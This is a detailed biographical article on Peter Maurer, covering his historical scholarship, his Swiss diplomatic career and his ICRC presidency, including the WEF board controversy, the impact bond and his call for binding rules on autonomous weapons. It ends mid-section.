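# Peter Maurer: Swiss diplomat and President of the International Committee of the Red Cross, 2012 to 2022

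## From historian to head of the Swiss diplomatic service, 1956 to 2012

Peter Maurer, born in the Swiss town of Thun in 1956, is a historian and diplomat who led the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) from July 2012 to the end of September 2022. The ICRC, founded in Geneva in 1863, protects and assists people in armed conflict and promotes the law of war. Maurer had previously spent twenty-five years in the Swiss diplomatic service, including more than five as ambassador to the United Nations in New York and about two as State Secretary, the foreign ministry's most senior diplomat. At the ICRC he called for binding international rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. He also drew criticism, much of it from former ICRC officials, over his links with business and the organisation's rapid growth. He now presides over the Basel Institute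 on Governance, a non-profit that works against corruption.

### A historian of wartime farming

Maurer studied history and international law in Bern and, for a time, in Perugia, Italy, and took his doctorate at the University of Bern, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *Dr Peter Maurer*. In 1984 he privately published a study of farm policy in Bern, *Landwirtschaftspolitik, Plan Wahlen, schweizerisches Anbauwerk*. The Zurich publisher Chronos issued it in 1985 as *Anbauschlacht*, roughly "the battle for cultivation". The place, date and private printing of the 1984 version suggest that the study was his doctoral thesis, though the library records do not label it as one.

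The book deals with a problem Switzerland had already faced in the First World War. Its farmers had specialised in cattle and dairy, partly for export, and the country imported important foods and its fertiliser. When war made imports scarce, prices rose, townspeople ate badly and hostility grew between town and country. In the 1930s the federal government began to steer farmers back towards crops. It went much further in the Second World War with the Plan Wahlen, named after Friedrich Traugott Wahlen, who was in charge of farm production at the Federal War Food Office. The government set a compulsory area of cropland for the country and a share for each canton, and the cantons divided their shares among the communes. Larger firms and private gardeners also had to grow food. Cropland doubled from about 183,000 hectares in 1934 to about 367,000 in 1944/45, but this was still far short of the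 plan's original figure of 500,000, and Switzerland never came close to feeding itself.

Maurer worked mainly from the federal archives. He treated the plan as the product of bargaining between officials, cantons and farmers' associations, and argued that its purpose was partly psychological, since a clerk who dug potatoes was also taking part in the country's defence. He attributed much of the plan's success to federalism, because Bern gained both efficiency and broad consent by securing the support of the cantons and communes for its decisions. He also recorded that by 1942 opposition had grown so strong that the government had to halve a planned extension of 100,000 hectares.

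Forty years later, the historian Béatrice Ziegler (2025), in *Nationaler Ausnahmezustand und individuelle Lebensbewältigung*, called the book an early milestone in a field that historians had otherwise largely neglected. Her own research in the canton of Aargau shows more conflict. The canton usually met its quota, but the authorities there imposed 43 fines and nine forced leases. The official in charge recalled that talks between canton and communes mostly went smoothly, and that friction began between the commune and the individual farm. Ziegler's findings add a local view more than they refute Maurer, who had studied federal policy. Federal files are a better source on agreement between authorities than on what a farmer working without help thought of the policy.

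### Representing a newcomer at the United Nations

Maurer joined the diplomatic service in 1987 and held posts in Bern and in Pretoria, South Africa. In 1996 he moved to New York as deputy head of the Swiss mission to the UN. Switzerland was then only an observer, so its diplomats could follow debates but had no vote in the General Assembly. In 2000 he returned to Bern with the rank of ambassador to run the foreign ministry's division for human security, a diplomatic term for the safety of people as distinct from the security of states.

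While he was there, in 2002, the Swiss voted to join the UN, and the country became its 190th member. In *The Contemporary ICRC and Its Critics*, the American political scientist David Forsythe (2024) contrasts Switzerland with Sweden, also neutral at the time, which had joined much earlier and had spoken out far more about the Vietnam War and apartheid. When Maurer returned to New York as ambassador in September 2004, he represented a state that had little experience as a member and, being outside the European Union, could not rely on the bloc's common positions. His later ICRC biography describes the job as integrating Switzerland into "multilateral networks". He had to find partners separately for each question, often among other small states.

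Maurer thought that the Security Council's make-up no longer matched the distribution of global power and was plainly undemocratic. But changing its membership requires an amendment to the UN Charter, to which all five permanent members must agree, and the talks had made almost no progress. Switzerland therefore tried to change the Council's working methods, which needs no amendment, and Maurer submitted proposals to make its proceedings more transparent. A second initiative concerned the UN's "terror lists" of people and groups whose assets states must freeze because of suspected links to terrorism. Critics objected that those listed had little means of contesting the decision. Swissinfo's *Respected Swiss mediator leaves UN in New York*, a farewell interview from 2010, credits Maurer with improving the legal basis for dealing with the lists.

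The same interview includes much praise from colleagues, most of it anonymous, and a Swiss public broadcaster was unlikely to question its country's departing ambassador critically, so it is better evidence of his method than of his results. Maurer said the highlights of his time there were the interesting negotiations, not necessarily his successes, and he listed those on the creation of the Human Rights Council and on the UN's emergency fund among them. He made a principle of talking to counterparts whom others considered difficult, such as those from Iran and Pakistan. Several sources inside the UN confirmed to Swissinfo that he also stayed on good terms with Ali Treki, the Libyan president of the General Assembly, during a crisis between Libya and Switzerland. Asked how he put up with the slow pace, Maurer pointed to his training as a historian and said, "You cannot force the hands of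 history." He thought that some matters were ripe and others were not, but that a good diplomat could speed up the ripening.

On 10 June 2009 the General Assembly elected Maurer to chair its Fifth Committee, which handles the UN's money and management, for a year from that September. He was the first Swiss to chair one of the Assembly's main committees, according to the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Peter Maurer elected as president the Budget Committee of the UN* (2009). The committee had two large items to settle that session, the budget for 2010 and 2011 and the scale that sets each member state's share of the regular budget. Any change that lowers one country's share raises another's, so the chair has to find a result that nearly every member can accept.

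Maurer admitted that it was hard to explain to outsiders why he liked the work, which sounds dull. He gave the example of a debate over the number of helicopters for a UN mission that ran into the early hours. He understood only then what was at stake for the delegates of Somalia, Burundi and the Democratic Republic of Congo, who urgently needed the aircraft.

Maurer also had a more direct connection with Burundi. The UN Peacebuilding Commission, an advisory body that supports countries coming out of war, forms a separate group of states for each country on its agenda, and its members elected him to chair the one for Burundi. These groups work to keep donors, the UN and the national government engaged after the fighting has stopped and attention has moved elsewhere. Of all his posts before 2012, this one was probably the closest to the places where the ICRC works.

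### State Secretary

In January 2010 the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member cabinet, chose Maurer as State Secretary for Foreign Affairs. He replaced Michael Ambühl, whom the cabinet had moved to a new post in the finance ministry to deal with a banking crisis, in which foreign governments were pursuing Swiss banks for helping their citizens evade tax. Swissinfo reported the reshuffle in *Veteran diplomat to take on financial headache*.

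Ambühl left on 1 March and Maurer took over that month, but he was still responsible for the Fifth Committee. For some weeks he did both jobs, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and compared it to living in two worlds at once. His last big task in New York was another all-night negotiation over the UN budget.

In Switzerland, a State Secretary is a career official, not a politician. The foreign minister, then Micheline Calmy-Rey, sits in the cabinet and answers for policy, while the State Secretary runs the diplomatic service under her. The job covered five directorates in Bern and some 150 missions abroad, according to *Peter Maurer*, a short biography from the ICRC. Ambühl's record gives an idea of the work it could involve. He had led the talks with the United States over the bank UBS, taken part in Swiss mediation over Iran's nuclear programme and, earlier, helped design a set of treaties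 with the European Union.

When Ambühl moved to the finance ministry, the tax and banking negotiations went with him, although he was to keep working with his former colleagues. Maurer therefore took over the office without its most visible responsibility. He held it for little more than two years. When the ICRC introduced him to the public in 2011, it described the scope of the post but named no particular negotiation, and his reputation as a negotiator comes from his time in New York.

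### The ICRC and the choice of its president

On 17 October 2011 the ICRC's governing board, the Assembly, appointed Maurer as the organization's next president. The ICRC (2011) announced the decision two days later. Maurer was to start a renewable four-year term on 1 July 2012. He would succeed Jakob Kellenberger, who had been president since 2000 and wished to retire at the end of his third term.

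The ICRC, which he was joining, is a private Swiss body with a special status in international law. Forsythe, interviewed for Swissinfo's *The ICRC today is a paradox*, counted this among its several paradoxes. Its main task is to protect and help the victims of war. Its delegates visit prisoners, bring in food and medical care, and remind the warring parties of their legal duties. The ICRC gave itself this mandate in the nineteenth century, and states later confirmed it in treaties. It belongs to the wider Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, along with national societies in nearly every country.

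International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, centres on the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. It limits how wars are fought and protects people who are not fighting or no longer can. Armies may not aim at civilians, and they must collect and care for the wounded of both sides and treat prisoners humanely. These rules apply regardless of who was right to go to war, so an invader and the country it has invaded owe the same duties to their captives.

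The ICRC's principles follow from this role. Neutrality means that it takes no side in hostilities or in political and ideological disputes. Independence means that it makes its own decisions, free of control by governments or other interests. Impartiality means that it gives aid according to need, regardless of nationality, religion or politics. All three principles have a practical reason. A commander who holds prisoners can refuse to let a delegate in, and will do so if he suspects that the delegate works for the enemy, so the ICRC depends on all armed parties believing it. Its neutrality is also separate from that of the Swiss state, which is a foreign policy that the government in Bern defines and can reinterpret, although outsiders can easily confuse the two.

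The president is the ICRC's public face and chief diplomat. He meets heads of state and military leaders to argue for access and for respect for the law, raises money, and speaks for the organisation, even on technical subjects such as the rules for cyber warfare. A director-general runs daily operations. Forsythe writes that the president's job can be dispiriting because the people he has to persuade keep disappointing him.

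The ICRC's governing body, the Assembly, elects the president. Swissinfo's *Top diplomat to head ICRC* described it as a committee of 15 to 25 members, all of them Swiss. Defenders of the all-Swiss rule usually argue that it prevents any great power or party to a war from gaining a seat. The drawback is that every member comes from one small country whose political, business and diplomatic circles overlap. The Assembly also keeps its deliberations secret for decades, so outsiders don't know who else was considered in 2011 or how the members voted. Forsythe says only that Maurer was apparently chosen without major opposition.

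He does report that Kellenberger had been Maurer's mentor in the foreign ministry and supported him for the presidency. Kellenberger had also been State Secretary for Foreign Affairs, from 1992 to 1999, before he moved to the ICRC in 2000, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jakob Kellenberger*. The ICRC thus took two presidents in a row from the top of the Swiss diplomatic service. It has continued to recruit leaders from the service since Maurer left. In October 2025 the Assembly chose Jürg Lauber, then Switzerland's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, as its next vice-president, according to the Swiss government's *Swiss diplomat Jürg Lauber elected ICRC new Vice-President* (2025).

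There are decent reasons for such appointments. A former State Secretary already knows many of the foreign ministers he will have to call, and Maurer had spent years talking to governments that others avoided. But moving from directing one government's diplomacy in June to leading an independent humanitarian organisation in July requires a good deal of trust from outsiders, and critics would later charge that under him the ICRC was too close to business and to the Swiss government. The worry has some basis in the organisation's history. Forsythe wrote in an earlier article, *The ICRC*, that it had at times been less independent, neutral and impartial than its image suggested, and that since about 1970 it had changed its structure to do better. None of this proves that the foreign ministry influenced the choice of 2011, but with the Assembly's papers closed, it can't be ruled out.

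The Federal Council quickly filled Maurer's old post, naming Yves Rossier, then head of the Federal Office of Social Security, as the next State Secretary on 11 January 2012 (Swiss government, *Appointment of the State Secretary and of the General Secretary*, 2012). Maurer took over from Kellenberger in Geneva on 1 July. The organisation's operations were larger and broader than in 2000 and its staff was much more international, though its board was still entirely Swiss.

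## Neutrality in practice: talks with warring parties and a seat at the World Economic Forum

Three months after taking office, Maurer explained how he meant to deal with fighters in an interview published in *ICRC* (2012), an anniversary issue of the organisation's journal, the International Review of the Red Cross. "Talking to all weapon bearers is a baseline for this organization," he said. He wanted delegates to try to change how fighters behave, as well as arrange safe passage for convoys. He thought the ICRC had perhaps handled this badly in the past by repeating the same arguments to every armed group and expecting to persuade them. Delegates should stop acting like schoolteachers, he argued, and instead learn how each group thinks and adapt their arguments to it, without changing their values or the legal standards. A twenty-page legal opinion, for example, is little help to a commander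 who wants to know which targets are lawful.

He held much the same view ten years later, in an exit interview with Swiss public television that Swissinfo published in English as *ICRC president*. He said that a negotiator who sees only a rapist or a terrorist across the table is no longer a credible intermediary, and that a negotiator has to listen and even show empathy. "But understanding does not mean excusing," Maurer added. He said he did raise violations of the law in such talks, while trying to put them in context. He considered neutrality "a practical principle" that let the ICRC do its work, though he knew that many people took it for cowardice.

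### Syria and Ukraine

Maurer went to Syria within his first few months as president. In a food warehouse there, he noticed that the UN refugee agency, the World Food Programme, the ICRC and the Qatar Red Crescent each put their aid together differently, and he wanted them to cooperate more. On the same day he discussed prison visits with the Syrian authorities, which he wanted the ICRC to handle without partners. The officials were worried about who would read the ICRC's reports. Maurer thought a guarantee of confidentiality was crucial to getting in return the individual interviews, complete lists of prisoners and repeated visits to the same prisons that delegates needed. A prisoner speaks more freely alone, and a delegate who comes back can find out whether the guards punished the prisoner for talking.

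In the Syrian case, Maurer described a negotiation rather than an agreement, so the case is better evidence of his method than of its results. It also shows a drawback of the method, since the public does not learn what delegates see. The BBC's *Why the Red Cross has to be neutral in the Ukraine conflict* (2022) reports that the ICRC had known for some time about the abuse of Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib when the photographs came out in 2004. It had chosen to keep visiting the prison and to press Washington in private. The ICRC has made exceptions, including public statements on the wars in Yugoslavia and Rwanda.

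The hardest case for defenders of silence is the ICRC's decision in 1942 not to protest publicly, although it had information about the Nazi murder of the Jews. It tried to reach the camps by diplomacy instead, with little success. The Austrian Red Cross' *With all who are suffering in war* discusses that failure and quotes a reply from Miriam Bradley, a scholar of international law, who argues that human rights groups and social media now expose war crimes without the Red Cross's help. If she is right, the ICRC's silence does less harm than it did in 1942, at least in wars that get wide attention.

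In March 2022, some weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Maurer spent five days in Ukraine, where he met the prime minister and the mayor of Kyiv. He then went to Moscow for two days and met the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, and a deputy defence minister. The ICRC (2022) listed the issues he had raised: safe routes out of cities under attack, the protection of civilians, visits to prisoners of war, the return of the dead and the search for the missing. At a joint press conference on 24 March, he said that he and Lavrov had discussed the Geneva Conventions and the duty to protect civilians, according to the Manila Bulletin's *ICRC chief, Russia discuss need to protect Ukraine civilians* (2022).

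Few people noticed the agenda, but photographs of the two men smiling and shaking hands caused an uproar. Just Security's *Neutrality in Humanitarian Actions Means Talking to All Parties to a Conflict* (2022) answered it with the argument in its title. LB.ua (2022) reported anger in Ukraine at the tone of the meeting and at the ICRC's plan for an office in Rostov-on-Don, in southern Russia. The Ukrainian Red Cross' *Official statement in connection with the visit of the President* stressed that the national society had no connection with the visit or the office. Some critics called for donors to boycott the ICRC, and others accused it of helping Russia to deport Ukrainians. The ICRC denied on 29 March that it wanted the office to "filter" Ukrainians, as CEPA's *Supping With the Kremlin Devil* recounts, and said that Rostov was part of a wider expansion of its aid. Around the same time, someone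 threw a Molotov cocktail at a Ukrainian Red Cross office, but the BBC gave no motive, so the attack can't be attributed to the photographs.

The ICRC flatly denied the charge of deportation, and its director-general, Robert Mardini, blamed a deliberate campaign of misinformation. In response to the complaint about the Moscow photograph, the Swiss historian Irène Herrmann pointed out that Maurer's meetings in Kyiv had been part of the same neutral work, and that photographs of those meetings, with handshakes and smiles, had hardly circulated. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks he favoured Russia, but a weaker one to the German political scientist Carsten Wieland, who thought that Russia would use a neutral organisation for its own purposes, because a friendly photograph from Moscow is useful to the Kremlin whatever happened in Kyiv the week before.

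When asked in the exit interview what he had achieved with Lavrov, Maurer pointed to what happened in the months that followed. In June 2022, he said, the two sides had exchanged the bodies of soldiers through the ICRC for the first time. Delegates had visited prisoners in both Russian-controlled and Ukrainian-controlled areas. The ICRC had also resolved more than 1,000 missing-person cases through its contacts with both governments. He called these steps modest but said they would have been impossible without breakthroughs in the dialogue and a basis of trust.

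The ICRC's statement from the day of the press conference confirms that Maurer raised the dead, the prisoners and the missing in Moscow, so he did not make up the connection afterwards. But the results come from the ICRC's own account, and he did not say how many prisoners the delegates visited, so their share of the total is unknown. The results also can't be credited to one meeting. The ICRC described the Moscow trip as part of an existing dialogue, and the exchange of bodies came more than two months later and needed Kyiv's consent as much as Moscow's. Safe routes out of besieged cities such as Mariupol were probably the most urgent request, and the BBC reported soon after the visit that repeated appeals for them had failed so far. Still, Maurer's case holds up well on the point that somebody had to talk to Moscow for any exchange to take place.

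Maurer was rather dismissive of the outcry, saying public perception was "not so important" as long as the people affected by the war and the warring parties accepted the ICRC. Mardini had sounded more worried that spring: "We need to ensure we are perceived as neutral and impartial." A group of former ICRC officials had been giving Maurer a similar warning for years, but about his ties to business.

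### The seat on the WEF board

The World Economic Forum (WEF), based in Geneva, brings business and political leaders together, most famously at its annual meeting in Davos. Corporations are its paying members. The WEF's *Peter Maurer Joins Foundation Board* (2014) announced his election on 3 November of that year. His fellow board members included the chairman of Nestlé, the heads of PepsiCo, Alibaba and the Russian bank Sberbank, and Christine Lagarde of the International Monetary Fund. The ICRC's headquarters did not announce the election. Forsythe reports that Thierry Germond, a retired ICRC official, was the first to spread the news, in 2015.

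The ICRC later defended the seat in *Better serving people in need through cooperation with the World Economic Forum*, arguing that membership gave Maurer "privileged access" to some of the world's most influential people, opened new diplomatic channels, and helped the ICRC find donors and corporate partners. It said he could also put humanitarian concerns on the WEF's agenda and explain to its members why neutral aid mattered. The journalist Imogen Foulkes, in Swissinfo's *Humanitarians and Davos*, thought that aid agencies needed to attend. In Davos they can speak privately with the government of a country at war, and companies and governments, not aid agencies, will do most of the rebuilding in places like Syria and Yemen. These are strong reasons to go to Davos, but the ICRC had been going for years before 2014, so the case for joining the board depends on what the seat added.

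Germond had worked for the ICRC for thirty-five years, starting in Nigeria during the Biafran war in the late 1960s, and had later headed its delegation in Brussels, which dealt with NATO and the European Union. On 28 August 2015 he sent Maurer a five-page letter objecting to the WEF seat, to what he saw as the ICRC's endorsement of free-market capitalism, to the number of Assembly members who shared that outlook, and to the ICRC's closeness to the Swiss foreign ministry. That January the ministry had declared the WEF a "neutral and impartial" international organisation, which Germond considered an abuse of both words. He believed that all this could make fighters less willing to accept the ICRC and so put its staff in danger.

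The worry about Bern and business had a precedent in the war in which Germond began his career. According to Swissinfo's *The ICRC as a Swiss political tool*, critics then accused the ICRC of providing "after-sale service" for Bührle, a Swiss arms maker that had illegally sold cannon to Nigeria. A special envoy from Bern was leading the ICRC's mission at the time.

Maurer replied to Germond on 5 October 2015 but did not persuade him. Germond wrote again that December, this time also to the Swiss president, and kept writing. At one point he demanded that the whole Assembly resign. Some at headquarters dismissed him as a left-wing agitator from the 1960s, and the tone and number of his letters probably made him easier to ignore.

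The people who came to share his concerns were harder to dismiss. Their group was called the G-25 after the twenty-five signatures it set out to collect, and its letter to Maurer in December 2016 had forty-four. The members included a former director-general and several former directors of operations, one of whom, André Pasquier, became the group's leader. Cornelio Sommaruga, president of the ICRC from 1987 to 1999, encouraged them without joining. He had worked to strengthen the organisation's independence from the Swiss government, a policy that Forsythe (2024), in *ICRC Relations with Bern*, contrasts with Maurer's era. His view of the WEF seat was that the president of the ICRC "can only be the president of the ICRC". Kellenberger, Maurer's mentor and predecessor, stayed out of the dispute.

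The G-25's best argument concerned the WEF's political positions, not capitalism. After Russia intervened in Ukraine in 2014, the WEF supported sanctions on certain Russians, and it also endorsed the defeat of the Islamic State group. Those positions may well have been reasonable for a forum of business leaders, but the ICRC has to be able to talk to Russian commanders and to jihadists, and its president was helping to govern an organisation that had taken sides against both. Maurer himself had said at the World Policy Conference in 2017 that the ICRC was more credible as a neutral organisation because states did not steer it, and that this status gave it access to difficult places. The G-25 could reasonably ask why the same logic didn't apply to the WEF.

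The ICRC's vice-president, Christine Beerli, met the critics once, in February 2017, but the ICRC's leaders changed nothing. Maurer's first term on the WEF board ended that year, and he asked for a second. The Assembly, which prefers to decide by consensus, could not reach one and approved his request by a split vote. Around the same time it gave him a second term as ICRC president, so some members evidently had doubts about the board seat but still had confidence in him. In early 2019 the ICRC tied itself more closely to the WEF through a memorandum of understanding that provided for a high-level meeting every year.

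By then the critics had gone to the press. *Le Monde* reported in December 2018 on an ethical crisis at the ICRC, and Maurer declined to be interviewed. Members of the Swiss parliament asked the cabinet about the neutrality of both organisations and got answers that Forsythe considers short and superficial. In July 2019 the G-25 asked the Standing Commission of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, a body linked to the Movement's international conference, to examine whether the ICRC was breaking the Movement's statutes. The commission declined and kept the matter off the agenda of that December's conference. Although the ICRC holds only two of the commission's nine seats, Forsythe thinks this makes it difficult to pursue anything there that the ICRC dislikes.

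### Business partners and the impact bond

The ICRC worked with companies before Maurer became president. Geneva banks supported it from its foundation, according to *The International Committee of the Red Cross and partnerships with the private sector* by Putman Cramer and Fleurinor, who worked for the ICRC but wrote in a personal capacity. In 2005 the ICRC set up a Corporate Support Group, whose members each pledge at least three million Swiss francs over six years. Private donations covered about 0.5% of its spending in 2005 and close to 3% in 2016, although the later figure also counts individuals and foundations. Its ethical rules forbid partnerships that affect its independence, and in 2017 it tightened its screening of companies. Critics still found some of its choices risky, and *The tormented soul of the ICRC* (Bussard, 2019) gives the cement maker LafargeHolcim and the Chinese news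 agency Xinhua as examples.

Putman Cramer and Fleurinor openly acknowledged that companies could benefit from working with the ICRC. It is sometimes almost the only international organisation in a fragile region, and its knowledge and contacts can help a partner enter a new market. Both thought this was defensible because a company that gains something from a project has a reason to stay with it. At least one former official, and later the G-25, objected when Maurer called such arrangements "win-win". They believed the Red Cross exists to serve people in need and should not promote profiting from their situation.

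The "humanitarian impact bond" of July 2017, the first of its kind, put this argument into practice. Private investors paid for a project in advance, and "outcome funders", mostly governments, repaid them according to the results. The British foreign ministry (FCDO), one of these funders, commissioned an evaluation, *ICRC Humanitarian Impact Bond for Physical Rehabilitation* (2022), which gives the sums. The reinsurer New Re invested 10 million francs, and investors found by the bank Lombard Odier added 8.6 million. The ICRC was to use the money to build three centres for people with physical disabilities, in Mali, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo, train their staff and test more efficient ways of running them. The outcome funders, Switzerland, Belgium, Italy, Britain and the Spanish foundation La Caixa, promised a total of up to 26.09 million francs.

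The payout depended on the number of patients who regained mobility with a device per local rehabilitation professional. The ICRC compared the new centres' ratio in the final year with that of its older centres in Africa, and an auditor visited a 5% sample of patients to confirm the results. If the new centres did worse than the old ones, investors would lose up to 40% of their stake, and the ICRC would owe them a payment worth 10% of their capital. Investors would make a profit only if the improvement exceeded 14%, and the most they could earn was 7% a year, for an improvement of 80%.

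The improvement was 9%. Investors got their capital back without a profit, and the outcome funders paid 19.23 million francs. Over 3,000 people had used the centres by July 2022, according to the ICRC's *First Humanitarian Impact Bond successfully brings physical rehabilitation services to conflict-affected communities* (2022), in which Maurer called the bond "a very powerful tool to diversify our funding". The evaluation was more mixed. The ICRC had planned five centres but raised enough money for only three. On a scale where 1 means as efficient as the older centres, Kinshasa scored 1.54, Maiduguri in Nigeria 0.80 and Mopti in Mali 0.67. Insecurity kept patients away from Maiduguri, and Mopti opened late and short of staff.

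Maurer's word "diversify" is also only partly accurate, because four governments had promised about 25 of the 26 million francs. The private money worked more like a loan, which public donors repaid. The bond did bring in La Caixa as a new donor, and it led funders to pay for efficiency tests they had been reluctant to support. But several people involved had told the evaluators at an earlier stage that ordinary grants could have achieved the same, according to the FCDO's *ICRC Humanitarian Impact Bond*.

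Staff at the ICRC and at some of the outcome funders shared the G-25's unease about profit, worrying that the scheme amounted to "making money off the poor". Belgium had to change its law before it could pay investors a return, which "took some convincing", its development minister, Alexander De Croo, said in Euromoney's *Red Cross launches humanitarian impact bond*. In the end nobody made a profit, and the contract gave investors no say over how the ICRC ran the centres. The remaining objection is one of principle, so the bond's results can't settle it.

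### Access against trust

Both sides in the WEF dispute wanted a neutral ICRC and accepted that its president has to meet powerful people. They disagreed about whether the access Maurer gained through such ties was worth the risk of damaging trust in the field.

There is little evidence that the harm occurred. *Humanitarians and Business* (Forsythe, 2024) concludes that the danger to field staff "did not materialize in any major way", though it could have. One reason may be that hardly anyone was paying attention. When Maurer spoke in Washington in May 2019, nobody in the audience asked about the controversy, and a commander who has never heard of the WEF board is unlikely to hold Maurer's seat on it against a delegate. Russia had the most obvious grievance but still received Maurer in 2022. The World Bank and other donors kept up or increased their support, which *Conclusion* (Forsythe,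 2024) attributes to the ICRC's reputation for neutrality and for acting well in conflicts.

There is also little evidence of benefit. The ICRC's list of positive outcomes consists mostly of contacts and discussions. It includes no sums and no case in which a conversation on the board led to access to a road or a prison. The impact bond offers one small test. Its backers held a side event at the WEF to find more outcome funders, and the evaluators recorded general interest but limited uptake. Switzerland and Belgium had already committed by then, after talks that Maurer had led with governments the ICRC knew well.

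Forsythe calls the seat "a mistake", though a relatively minor one in the long run and mainly a matter of appearances. He argues that a strictly humanitarian body should not promote any economic system or appear to be part of an unelected economic elite. That seems about right, since Maurer could have kept meeting most of the same people in Davos as a guest. Maurer would not discuss the seat with outsiders, and before Forsythe met him in 2019, ICRC staff told Forsythe not to bring up the WEF. Some insiders were more troubled that Maurer had shut down open debate on the subject inside the organisation.

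## Maurer's call for binding rules on autonomous weapons

In an online briefing on 12 May 2021, Maurer asked states to write binding international rules that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict all others. Most of his diplomacy consisted instead of private talks about existing rules. The proposal was the official position of the ICRC, which had spent years on legal analysis and talks with experts, and Maurer's role was to announce and defend it. In the published speech, he nearly always says what "we" recommend, so it is unclear whether his personal views differed. The ICRC (2021) explained its reasons more fully in a position paper, which it shared with participants right after the briefing.

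### How an autonomous weapon works

After a person switches on or launches an autonomous weapon, it acts without human intervention. Its sensors collect information from the surroundings, and the system compares this with a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing it is meant to hit. When something matches, the weapon fires. The user therefore doesn't choose the specific target, and may not know what the weapon will strike, or exactly where and when. A drone operator who picks out one truck on a screen and fires at it is not using an autonomous weapon, no matter how much software helps guide the missile.

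Maurer gave the example of a weapon meant to strike vehicles that carry soldiers. Civilian buses of a similar shape trigger its sensor, and it starts striking all the buses over a wide area while the user has no way to switch it off. This can happen without a malfunction, because the buses match the weapon's target profile, which is too crude to tell them from military transports.

The ICRC's definition depends on what triggers the strike, so it covers some fairly old and simple machines as well as those that use artificial intelligence. Warships and military bases have defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and some tanks carry similar protection. Some loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, can strike radars on their own. Some experts describe landmines as crude autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC's paper, armed forces in 2021 mostly used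 autonomous weapons against military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and with a human operator watching. The ICRC knew of none in use against people, apart from landmines.

Maurer was more worried about future weapons. Armed forces were interested in weapons that could attack more kinds of target, over larger areas and for longer, including in cities. Many of these forces would not have to buy new hardware, because a software upgrade, or even just a change in military doctrine, would be enough to let existing weapons fire without an operator's decision. Remote-controlled "sentry guns" at some borders and bases could already pick out human targets by themselves. As far as the ICRC knew, an operator still had to authorise the shot, but manufacturers had offered versions that did not require authorisation.

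### Two bans and four kinds of limit

Maurer recommended that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, ban those that target people and regulate the rest.

The ICRC called weapons unpredictable if people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain their effects. It was mainly concerned with machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data and even its developers may struggle to explain the results. A weapon that keeps learning after launch may also change what it attacks. Neither the lawyer who reviews an unpredictable weapon nor the commander who uses it can judge whether an attack will be lawful. The ICRC did not say how much understanding is sufficient, which a treaty would have to settle.

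The second ban would cover any autonomous weapon that its makers design, or its users employ, to apply force to human beings.

For all other autonomous weapons, Maurer proposed four kinds of limit:

- on targets, for example only typically military objects such as tanks or incoming missiles
- on how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale
- on the situations in which armed forces may use it, for example only where there are no civilians
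- on the human role, so that an operator can supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off.

The ICRC based these limits on what armed forces were already doing, so the third recommendation was fairly modest in 2021. It would largely have turned existing practice into law before the practice changed.

### The reasons

The humanitarian reason for binding rules is the risk of harm to civilians and soldiers, which grows when the user can't foresee what the weapon will hit. Maurer also warned that in a crisis, an autonomous weapon could escalate the fighting before anyone had the time or means to stop it.

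The legal case for binding rules begins with the duties IHL places on people, which a weapon can't take over. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through wounds, surrender or capture. Maurer asked how injured soldiers would be spared if nobody was there to recognise their condition. People surrender and react to wounds in many different ways, and civilians can join the fighting and leave it again, so it is very hard to write a target profile that separates people who may be attacked from those who may not. A person's status can also change between launch and strike. The ICRC found it difficult to imagine a realistic use of autonomous weapons against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Some objects, such as warships, are much easier to classify because they remain military targets. But a civilian vehicle that soldiers borrowed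 in the morning may be back with its owner by the afternoon.

The ethical reason for binding rules would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes. Maurer thought most people could agree that an algorithm should not determine who lives or dies. Software has no moral responsibility for what it does, and in the ICRC's view, killing someone without human deliberation fails to recognise the victim's dignity. Leaving the decision to software also removes the possibility that a soldier will hold fire even when the law would allow a shot.

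This argument seems to justify a wider ban than the one Maurer proposed. Tanks have crews, so an algorithm that selects a tank also determines who dies, yet he named tanks as a target states could still allow. The ICRC acknowledged that people who share the ethical concern don't always make clear whether it should rule out all autonomous weapons, those that endanger people, or only those aimed directly at people. It considered the last group the worst. The legal reason explains much better why Maurer drew the line between people and objects, since a tank is nearly always a lawful target and a person often is not.

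### From general limits to a treaty

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons publicly in 2011, before Maurer became president, and from 2015 it urged states to agree on limits. It left open whether these should be binding law, policy standards or shared practices until 2021, when it called for binding law and said in more detail what the law should contain. Maurer said new rules were needed to clarify how existing law constrains these weapons and to add to it where it falls short, including on ethical questions. He pointed out that states had acted early in the past, as when they prohibited blinding laser weapons.

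He left the content of any rules to states and was willing to accept a political declaration or common standards alongside them. His recommendations did not bar other new digital technology in war, such as systems that make weapons more precise or improve human decisions. An army could therefore go on using software that analyses images and suggests targets, as long as a person chose among them. This exception may turn out to be large, because an operator who approves each suggestion within seconds is still formally choosing the target. The ICRC itself warned that growing speed and scale could leave operators unable to deliberate properly.

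Maurer returned to the subject in December 2021, in a recorded statement to the Sixth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States meet in Geneva under this treaty to discuss limits on particular weapons, and they had been discussing autonomous weapons there for eight years. Maurer repeated the recommendations from May and also urged states to decide to start negotiating a new legal instrument. They did not, and they gave the group of government experts that had been studying the question a new mandate, whose direction the ICRC found unclear.

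### Objections and replies

Armed forces want autonomous weapons for practical reasons. Supporters told the ICRC, or argued publicly, that these weapons can react faster than a human operator, close off an area without soldiers, operate in large numbers with few staff, and continue an attack when the enemy jams communications. The last advantage is particularly hard to reconcile with Maurer's proposal, because a commander who has lost contact with a weapon can neither supervise it nor switch it off. A strict rule on supervision would therefore forbid one of the most valuable uses of autonomy.

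The ICRC also replied to several arguments against new law without naming the states that made them. Those states would probably have put the arguments more strongly themselves.

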